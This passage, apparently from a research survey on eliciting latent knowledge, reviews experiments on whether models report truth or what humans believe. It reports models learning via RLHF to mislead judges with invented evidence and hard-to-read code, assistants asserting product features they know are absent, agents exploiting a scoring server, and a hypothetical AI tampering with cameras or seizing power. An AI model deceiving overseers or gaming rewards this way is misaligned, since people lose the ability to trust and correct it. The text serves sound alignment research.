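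Trainers can do better if they know how the person forms her beliefs and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where standard RLHF had gone wrong. The correction produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed therefore fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

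The problem would disappear if the person reasoned perfectly and knew exactly which policy she was judging, since she could work out its average results without observing them, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Partial knowledge may not help. A judge who knew only the proportions in the million-plan example would stop trusting the footage and give every safe-looking plan a 10 per cent chance of protecting the diamond. She would be right on average, but all 1,000 of these plans would have the same score, so the search would be no better at choosing between them.

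### What the answers are for

In the question thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, Christiano says the hope is to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If overseers knew everything the model knows, this would just be RLHF. He is concerned about cases where the model understands something the overseers don't. ELK is meant to bring out the key information so that the overseers can tell whether an action's consequences are good. He adds that the same difficulty arises if people train an AI to evaluate actions and then search for actions it rates highly, as the SmartVault does.

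In the vault example, the owner would watch the forecast footage and ask whether it shows what is really happening in the room. Christiano and colleagues point out that a "no" is enough for her to reject a plan, even if she doesn't understand how the tampering works or anything else about the AI's reasoning.

Another contributor to the thread calls ELK one component of good human feedback. A more ambitious version of ELK leaves less for the rest of the system to do. If a reporter's answer counted only when the person had understood it correctly, very simple training on that person's approval might be enough, but most of the work would go into building the reporter.

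Christiano and colleagues illustrate a fuller plan with a deliberately silly AI called Cakey, which people train to bake delicious cakes. Once it is capable enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten. To avoid this, instead of training Cakey, trainers would search for the knowledge that would let a person with AI assistants bake equally well. They would use ELK to connect that knowledge to concepts such as people being alive. The assisted person would then score predicted futures, and trainers would use her scores to train a safer AI. Christiano and colleagues think much of the plan's difficulty lies in ELK. Even if every step worked, the new AI might behave well in training and seek power afterwards.

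### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to plain questions with clear right answers, which they call narrow elicitation. The reporter doesn't have to teach new concepts or settle borderline cases. As Cotra explained in the discussion of the report, this still includes thefts that rely on technology no person could understand, because people can understand that the diamond is gone.

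Most of these questions are about why things look normal. If a camera shows people living happily, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a film, the people could be actors, or tiny computers could be controlling some of their neurons. In these cases, things look normal only because somebody has worked to make them look that way. A narrow reporter has to tell these cases apart from the ordinary one, but it doesn't have to describe them. It could even attribute the result to chance, as long as it didn't give the ordinary explanation.

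Suppose someone replaces a chair with an identical one while its owner is out of the room. It would be plainly wrong to tell the owner that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even though it may be debatable whether a chair replaced piece by piece is still "the same" chair.

Charlie Steiner objected in the same discussion that human judgements depend on the details of how people model the world, and that optimisation may find the cases where those details matter. This is a serious problem when searching over a million plans, because the search could favour plans that satisfy only the literal wording of a question. Christiano and colleagues argue that borderline answers shouldn't be necessary, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The owner could therefore reject any plan that doesn't get a clear "yes", but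 this protects her only if the reporter treats borderline cases as unclear.

#### Leaving the hard questions for later

Christiano and colleagues think plain facts about safety may be enough for choosing plans, even though those facts don't determine what kind of future would be good. Their reason is that an AI that keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser can leave the hard questions to their future selves.

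One proposal is to use eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to guide an AI's choices. A person compares possible versions of herself a day from now, using ELK to check what has happened to each, and chooses the one she would most trust to decide for her. If one version has missed a meal and another has eaten, she will probably prefer the second. The chosen version makes the same kind of choice about the next day, and so on. The AI predicts these choices and takes the action that the last version in the chain would like best. It doesn't need to know in detail what she will want, because keeping people safe and acquiring resources they can use later will be useful for many aims.

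The argument assumes that keeping people safe is compatible with acquiring those resources, and that people are content for AI to wait while they work out what they want. Errors can also accumulate. If each handover had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a chain of 100 would have only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an error. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since they make choices every day that affect who they will become.

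#### Changes that nobody would notice

Narrow elicitation doesn't detect subtle manipulation. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote her life to making paperclips. Every plain question about her safety has a reassuring answer. A narrow reporter can't distinguish a clever influence that works for reasons she doesn't understand from random noise in her surroundings.

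This brings the selection effect back, because an AI that serves her future self's preferences might find it simpler to make that future self easy to please than to do what she wanted. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose having people in one possible future judge the others, so that manipulating the people in a future couldn't improve that future's score.

Christiano and colleagues would deal with the advertisement by comparing it with others she might have seen. She had no strong preference between them beforehand, and almost all the versions of her who saw a different one think the paperclip plan is bad. The AI could give more weight to what most versions conclude, without knowing how the manipulation worked. But Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether the AI could answer the necessary questions about events that didn't happen, including what other agents might have done. The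 majority view can also mislead, because if most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, madness would look like the normal result of careful thought.

Wei Dai asked in the discussion why the method wouldn't filter out a friend's good arguments as well as manipulation. The reply was that it would indeed filter out anything that significantly changed a person's values, unless she specifically wanted it. If she can't tell whether her friend is helping or manipulating her, she can't use this version of ELK to find out.

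### A reward that follows the facts

To reward an AI for understanding what is happening, the reward has to change when the facts change and the appearances don't. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be two states of the predictor with the same observations *o*, where the diamond is safe in *z*₁ and gone in *z*₂. A score S for plans meets this condition if

S(*z*₁) > S(*z*₂)

A score computed from *o* alone can't meet this requirement, just as labels based on *o* alone couldn't reward the direct translator for distinguishing the two states. Adding a reporter's answer R(*z*) makes the score *f*(*o*, R(*z*)). If R is the human simulator, the score is *f*(*o*, H(*o*)), which is the same in both states, but with the direct translator it can be higher for *z*₁.

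The reward also has to depend on the right fact across the plans that the search will consider. If the owner penalised any plan that wrote to the camera's memory, some pairs of plans with identical footage would get different scores. But the search could still avoid the penalty by choosing a plan that hangs a painted screen in front of the lens.

Occasional inspections are one way to make the reward depend on the facts. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy judgements with a few laborious ones based on full observation. Suppose the owner gives each safe-looking plan a reward of 1, but opens the vault after a random 1 per cent of them and changes the reward to −10 if the diamond has gone. A protective plan still earns 1, while a tampering plan earns an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89. If the search ranks plans by this average reward, all 100 protective plans now rank above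 all 900 tampering ones.

Inspecting the diamond afterwards fails if the plan leaves a fake that convinces the inspector, because the inspection result is then misleading too. It also comes too late if a single bad plan would be a catastrophe.

When people can't check the facts, trainers need other ways to get true answers. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks people can't supervise, using data sets built to include three realistic difficulties. They also tried ensembling, which combines several predictors, and combining methods that use no labels with methods that generalise from easy cases to hard ones. These two approaches sometimes did better than the existing methods, but no technique reliably performed well on all three difficulties.

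## What language models trained on fallible labels learn to say

Experiments can partly settle whether a trained network behaves like the direct translator or the human simulator. Christiano proposed one in July 2021, a few months before the ELK report. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* describes a test of whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check its answers will also answer honestly where they can't.

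His example is a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and word meanings with a textbook and a dictionary, but they can't judge its answers about tone. The model has learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The trainers reward good answers about grammar and word meanings, and then bilingual speakers grade the model's answers about tone.

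| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested |

Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without the middle row. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the author is angry or sad. Trainers can penalise such replies to exclude models that go completely wrong on the new category. The remaining models either tell the truth about tone or have "learned how to bullshit effectively". Since they already have to tell the truth in the other two categories, telling it in all three might be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent.

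He wanted only three to five categories, although networks usually generalise better from a thousand. The case that matters has only a few big jumps, from questions people can answer quickly, to those that need careful thought, to those that need very thorough analysis, to those people never get right.

He did not expect models like GPT-3 to tell people what they want to hear, so a good result would not have removed his long-term worry, but it would have suggested that this worry was the main remaining reason for pessimism. He thought a model that learned to sound convincing about tone without being accurate would seriously challenge the most optimistic views of alignment. His biggest concern about the experiment was that the model had already read text resembling honest answers about French, but not text resembling convincing nonsense about it. He suggested that a game such as Go or StarCraft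 would be a fairer test if the model had read nothing about it.

*New paper shows truthfulness and instruction following don't generalize by default* describes an early test of a similar kind. Researchers trained reward models, which score other models' answers, on generic instructions such as writing a healthy grocery list. These reward models did poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They gave higher scores to answers that resembled internet text.

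### Truth, imitation and ignorance

A wrong answer in such an experiment can have two causes. Suppose a labeller believes that a program works when it doesn't, and the model also answers that it works. The model may be reproducing the labeller's belief, which is human simulation, or it may be unable to find the bug. To tell these apart, experimenters need to know the truth and the labeller's answer, and they need evidence of what the model knows that doesn't come from the answer they are testing.

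Experiments on language models also differ from the SmartVault, where the predictor forecasts physical events. In a language model, one network both predicts and answers, and most of what it predicts is text that people wrote. It therefore learns about people's beliefs from the start. The experimenters also need the true answers to score the model, so they can study questions that fooled a particular labeller, but not questions that would fool everyone.

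### Weak models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human labeller with a small model. Working at OpenAI, they trained a small model on true answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the true answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

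PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the student is the large model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on true ones. In an image-recognition experiment, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 and the ceiling 74.9. The student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42 per cent.

A perfect simulator of the supervisor would have a PGR of zero, but almost every student did better than its supervisor. On 22 language benchmarks that Burns and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the supervisor was nearly as strong as they were, and almost nothing when it was very weak. Students did worst on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, usually recovering about 10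 per cent. This result matters because judging which of two replies people should prefer is closer to what alignment requires than answering benchmark questions is.

#### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues cite the human simulator as a reason to look for copied mistakes, and they found some. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 points on the reward-model data, but identifying that moment requires the true answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises, on theoretical grounds, against training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

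They also measured how often the student and supervisor agreed. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. These students must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes, because a student that repeated none could agree with the supervisor only where the supervisor was right.

For yes-or-no questions, we can say more. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy and *q* the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Where it is wrong, they are opposites. Hence

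agreement − student's accuracy = (1 − *a*)(2*q* − 1)

The student agrees with its supervisor less often than it is correct only if it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues got agreement this low in a few cases, using a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. It helped less, or did harm, when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student.

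The confidence loss is a regularizer that favours the answers the student is already most confident in. In these experiments, those answers were usually true. If a model were most confident in the answers a person would give, the same term would strengthen the human simulator.

#### Why a small model is an easy labeller to outgrow

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, contrary to the expectation that a more capable model will predict its labellers better and so copy more of their errors. But pretraining gives a large language model little practice at predicting a small model's errors and a great deal at predicting human ones. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and the problem they care about, and warn that it may make their results look too good.

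One experiment controlled how easy the labels' errors were to copy. It used simple classifiers trained on the internal features a model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student trained on the supervisor's labels and did little better than the supervisor. When it instead trained on true labels flipped at random until they were just as inaccurate, it did far better than its labels. Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can produce very different students, as one would expect if only predictable errors favour a simulator.

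Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, which resembles ARC's plan of labelling only easy cases. These models did well on the full range of puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Since the labels contained no errors, the models can't have failed by imitating a mistaken labeller.

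#### What the ceiling measures

Comparing the student with the ceiling model partly separates imitation from ignorance in weak-to-strong experiments. Suppose a supervisor gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, the student repeats 15 of these mistakes, and the ceiling model gets only 6 of the same 30 questions wrong. Then at least 9 of the repeated mistakes are on questions the ceiling model gets right, so they can't be due to a limit on the model's ability. The comparison doesn't quite measure what the model already knew, because training on true answers may also teach it something.

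The large model may also have been trained on the answers, because benchmark questions, or similar ones, appear on the internet. Burns and colleagues suspect that knowledge never stated in a model's training data would be harder to elicit. They ran the image experiment partly for this reason. Its strong models had learned from images without category labels, and they still outperformed their supervisor.

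### Training on human approval

When people are the judges, training can produce errors that are harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models of about seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The 35 people who judged answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 who judged programs were students with Python experience. All earned more for correct judgements.

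None of the rewards was designed to produce misleading output. For the questions, one reward model was trained on careful human judgements of such arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the data set. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because the judges in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The rule matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

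| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges still used the full three minutes on the questions after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, but the outputs had changed. The first model had always invented evidence. After training, its inventions were more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The second model wrote tangled programs that judges found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent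 of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3 per cent, and judges had spotted its error easily.

The human simulator in the SmartVault has to match a belief that the footage has already produced, because the reporter's answer doesn't alter the footage. When a model writes an argument or program for a judge, its output is part of what the judge sees, so the model can also earn approval by changing what the judge believes.

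Wen and colleagues did not measure what the models knew. They can distinguish correct outputs from outputs that people approve of, but a small model that argues for a wrong answer may not have understood the passage. When they rewarded actual correctness in a further run, correctness improved and the model's remaining errors misled people much less often. This shows that the flawed reward caused the misleading outputs, but not that the first models knew the right answers and withheld them, since a better reward can also teach a model new skills.

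### When the model has the answer in front of it

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this doubt by giving the model the facts. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In the paper's simulated shop, a customer who can see only the price asks an assistant whether a product has a certain feature, such as 5G support on a phone. The assistant has a table that lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or omits it.

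The assistants had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified each assistant's reply as claiming the feature, denying it or being uncertain. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Assistant's table | Claims the feature, before | Claims the feature, after | Reply matches the table, before | Reply matches the table, after |
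|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

In the second row, a matching reply is one that expresses uncertainty.

The three conditions look the same to the customer, so they closely resemble two SmartVault states with identical footage. A reporter that answered only from what the customer could see would claim the feature equally often in every row. Training reduced the difference between the first and last rows from 75.7 percentage points to 29.9. The model's answers still depended on the facts, but much less than before, so training had moved it most of the way from a translator towards a reporter that ignores the facts.

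Liang and colleagues also compared what the models claimed with what they appeared to believe. To estimate belief, they put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to each option. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the belief, a number from 0 to 1, and the claim, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others a probability of 0.1. If it asserts only the first five, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts four of the unlikely ones, *r* falls to one third and the index rises to about 0.67. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would have an index of 0 too, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs.

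Feedback training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Customers still gave more than 80 per cent of replies the top rating.

They also report that training increased false claims more when the assistant had no information than when it knew the feature was missing. The increase was larger in percentage points (64 versus 56) but smaller in relative terms, since the rate became about four times as high when the assistant had no information and almost six times as high when it knew the feature was missing. By either measure, the model made many false claims about facts it had been given.

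Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating all three outcomes, because the experimenters control whether the model knows. But the prompt states this knowledge plainly, while ELK concerns knowledge that a model has developed itself and that may not match human concepts. The customer also has no settled belief about the feature for the model to reproduce. The trained assistant gives the answer the customer hopes for, which is a form of sycophancy.

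#### Beliefs measured by asking again

The multiple-choice question makes up for the lack of a separate predictor by testing the same network in a different way. MASK, a benchmark that Anthropic has used to study lying, works similarly. It compares a model's answer about a fact in a neutral setting with its answer under pressure, for example when the model is made responsible for someone's public image. If the two answers contradict each other, the model has not reported its belief. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, the benchmark counts it as honest but mistaken.

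*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to keep models from stating things they believe to be false. The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. In ELK, a test that looks for contradictions between a model's answers to neutral questions and its answers under pressure would not detect a human simulator, because it would give the human answer in both settings.

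### Training without labels

If fallible labels teach a model to reproduce human mistakes, trainers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

α · Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

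The sum measures how well the model can predict each label *yᵢ* for an example *xᵢ* from the other labeled examples, and α sets its weight. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and fixes contradictions as they appear.

For example, take the claim that honesty is more harmless than lying, the claim that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, so there are four possible sets of labels. In two of these sets, the more harmless options are honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, and no single idea of harmlessness explains both labels. The model finds one of the other two sets much more likely because it has already learned what people mean by "harmless".

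| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are correct answers except in the third row, where they are single human judgements. The last row is the most relevant to ELK because people are bad at the task. Five annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time on the test questions, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8 per cent accurate, hardly better than guessing. The model fell short of its full ability when prompted with those labels, but nearly reached it when prompted with its own coherent labels.

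In these tasks, training on correct answers again gives a rough estimate of what the model can do. ICM scores within about a point of that estimate, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from gaps in the model's knowledge. TruthfulQA also offers some evidence that the model isn't imitating popular belief, since many people get its questions wrong. But the internet has many corrections of common misconceptions, and a model could have learned from them which answer better-informed authors give.

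Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure how highly that model rated the replies, not whether the replies were true.

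#### Which coherent answer the method finds

Coherence alone doesn't identify the truth. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. There was no reason for the model to connect quality with the sun, and internal coherence maximization (ICM) did no better than chance. That failure is harmless, but a human simulator's answers could also form a coherent set, because people's beliefs about a topic are mostly consistent and a model trained on human text is good at predicting one belief from others.

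*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, shows that the most coherent behaviour is the one with the shortest description, when the pretrained model defines description length. ICM therefore works like a penalty on complexity. Whether it favours the truth or human opinion depends on which the pretrained model can describe more briefly, and for a model of human text that could vary by topic.

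Canavan and colleagues built three difficulties into their data sets, two of which are relevant here. In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a certain character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In others, one solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. Performance fell more when the added feature stood out more to the model, and the character's opinion stood out most. In another test, political statements had two independent labels, one for accuracy and one for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues replaced ICM with a method that takes less compute and that other work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy.

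They also tested whether the methods could detect ignorance, by mixing solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how society ought to work. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. All the existing methods did significantly worse on these data sets than on ordinary ones. An owner who relied on such a method would sometimes get a confident answer where the model had no knowledge, and couldn't easily tell when this had happened.

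### Weak supervision in 2026

*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its labels are right, then trains a strong model only on the labels that score well. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, strong models trained this way matched those trained on true answers and sometimes beat them. They could then provide labels for even stronger models, and the gains accumulated over successive rounds.

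This is a much better result than Burns and colleagues got from ordinary training, but it uses two things the SmartVault's owner lacks. The first is a set of examples for the filter to learn from, where someone knows whether each label is right. The second is access to the labeller's internal state. Trainers can't read a human's internal state the way they can read a model's activations, and a labeller fooled by a perfect screen may show no sign of doubt anyway.

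The largest reported improvement came from AI agents doing the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap on a chat data set. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 per cent for about $18,000.

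The agents could send their attempts to a server that scored them using the true answers, and that feedback would not exist for questions people can't check. Even with the answers on the server, Anthropic reports that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and it considers designing measures that resist this to be the main bottleneck. Recovering 97 per cent of the gap also doesn't show whether the remaining errors are the supervisor's or the student's own. The Decoder reports in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production", so the method that nearly closed the gap between two small models did not carry over to the setting where Anthropic would have used it.

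## Reading the answer from the network's internal states

When a model's output is in doubt, researchers can look at the computation behind it. As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of activations and passes it to the next layer. If the network has worked out that a statement is false, the activations may contain a trace of this even when the network outputs "true".

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to find such a trace. It reads the activations and leaves the network itself unchanged. The usual kind is linear. If *a* is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

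p(*a*) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *w* holds a weight for each activation, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers often describe this work as looking for a "truth direction". At a layer with 4,096 activations, the probe has only 4,097 numbers to learn.

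### A probe is also a reporter

A probe takes a network's internal state and returns an answer, so it is a reporter in the ELK sense. If people label its training statements, the direct translator and the human simulator can both fit the labels, as with other reporters. Suppose a network represents both whether a statement is true and whether most people believe it. A probe could read either, because both fit the labels wherever the labellers are right. Where the labellers repeat a common misconception, popular belief fits better.

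A linear probe has an advantage over the reporters discussed so far because it is far too simple to simulate a person by itself. It can give the human answer only if the network has already computed that answer. This might rule out the human simulator if the predictor had no model of people. But a language model is trained to predict what people write, so its activations may contain the labeller's opinion in a form at least as easy to read as the truth.

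A probe may also pick up something unrelated to truth or belief. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) points out that earlier work mostly trained probes on one or a few data sets and tested them on the same or similar ones. If the false statements in a data set happened to be longer, for example, a probe that measured length would seem to detect falsehoods until someone tested it on data without that pattern.

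### Searching for truth without labels

If the labels cause the tie, one response is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find a truth direction from unlabelled questions. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the network's activations for both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" example and the average "No" activations from every "No" example. It then looks for a linear probe that minimises the average of

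[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the two versions. The first part is zero when they add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the other part penalises it for leaving both probabilities high. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, its loss is 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which in the first case gives 0.85 for "Yes".

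The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe with every answer reversed scores just as well. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, so the evaluation used labels for this one choice.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests CCS on six language models and ten data sets, which cover tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive and choosing the more sensible ending for a story. It leaves one model out of the averages because that model had been trained on nine of the ten data sets.

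| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, after balancing its answers | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% |

The balancing in the second row corrects a model's tendency to prefer one answer whatever the question.

Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions, to make the model more likely to answer wrongly too. These prompts had little effect on most models, but they lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so the misleading prompts had changed the model's answers without removing the information that CCS used.

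However, people could answer all of these questions, so a direction for "what a person would say" would have done about as well as a direction for truth, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. The loss can't distinguish them either, because the human simulator's answers are as consistent across negations as the translator's.

### Finding the most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes well beyond human beliefs. Take any feature *h* that sorts questions into two groups, coded 0 and 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then

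[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

Every such feature therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. They also proved that, once a small asymmetry in the original formula is corrected, any probe can be converted into one with the same loss that sorts the questions in any chosen way.

The proofs show that these probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe could compute them from a real network's activations or that training would find them. Whether training finds them depends on inductive bias, as it did for the reporters. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with three language models of 11 to 70 billion parameters.

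In the first experiment, researchers ended a random half of the prompts about film reviews with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". On a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two other label-free methods then did no better than chance at identifying positive reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

In a more realistic version, each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the probes had found a representation of her beliefs. Alice's opinion and the proposed answer each contained the word "positive" or "negative", so a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two words matched.

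That explanation fits their next experiment less well, because Alice hadn't yet given an opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but did well on everything else. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values. The other two methods usually gave the right answer. Of all these results, the CCS probes' errors most resemble a human simulator, because they matched what a particular person would say instead of the truth.

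The consistency requirement may not be what makes CCS work. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, without using the logic of negation. The two methods agreed far more than their accuracy alone would explain. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the underlying assumption, which is that once CCS has removed the most salient difference between the paired texts, their final words, the next most salient difference is knowledge.

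These methods also tend to do worse when one answer is rare, as successful tampering would be in the SmartVault's trusted data. In a 2026 stress test, Canavan and colleagues trained probes to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The label-free methods did poorly even when half the training sequences were malicious, partly because they responded to features such as length. They often got worse when 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences were safe. Some methods also failed on a mixture of maths problems and political opinions because the clearest division was between maths and politics. In each case, a user without labels would see a confident classifier, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

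### Models with a planted error

To find out whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model whose output is predictably wrong about things it can get right. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve data sets. Each prompt contained a name, and training rewarded the correct answer if the name was Alice (not the film expert) and a particular mistake if it was Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. In problems about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

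The main test copies the situation of a trainer who can label only easy cases. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The hard questions were those in which the smaller of the two numbers was large.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. When training and testing both used questions of all difficulties, it recovered 89 per cent.

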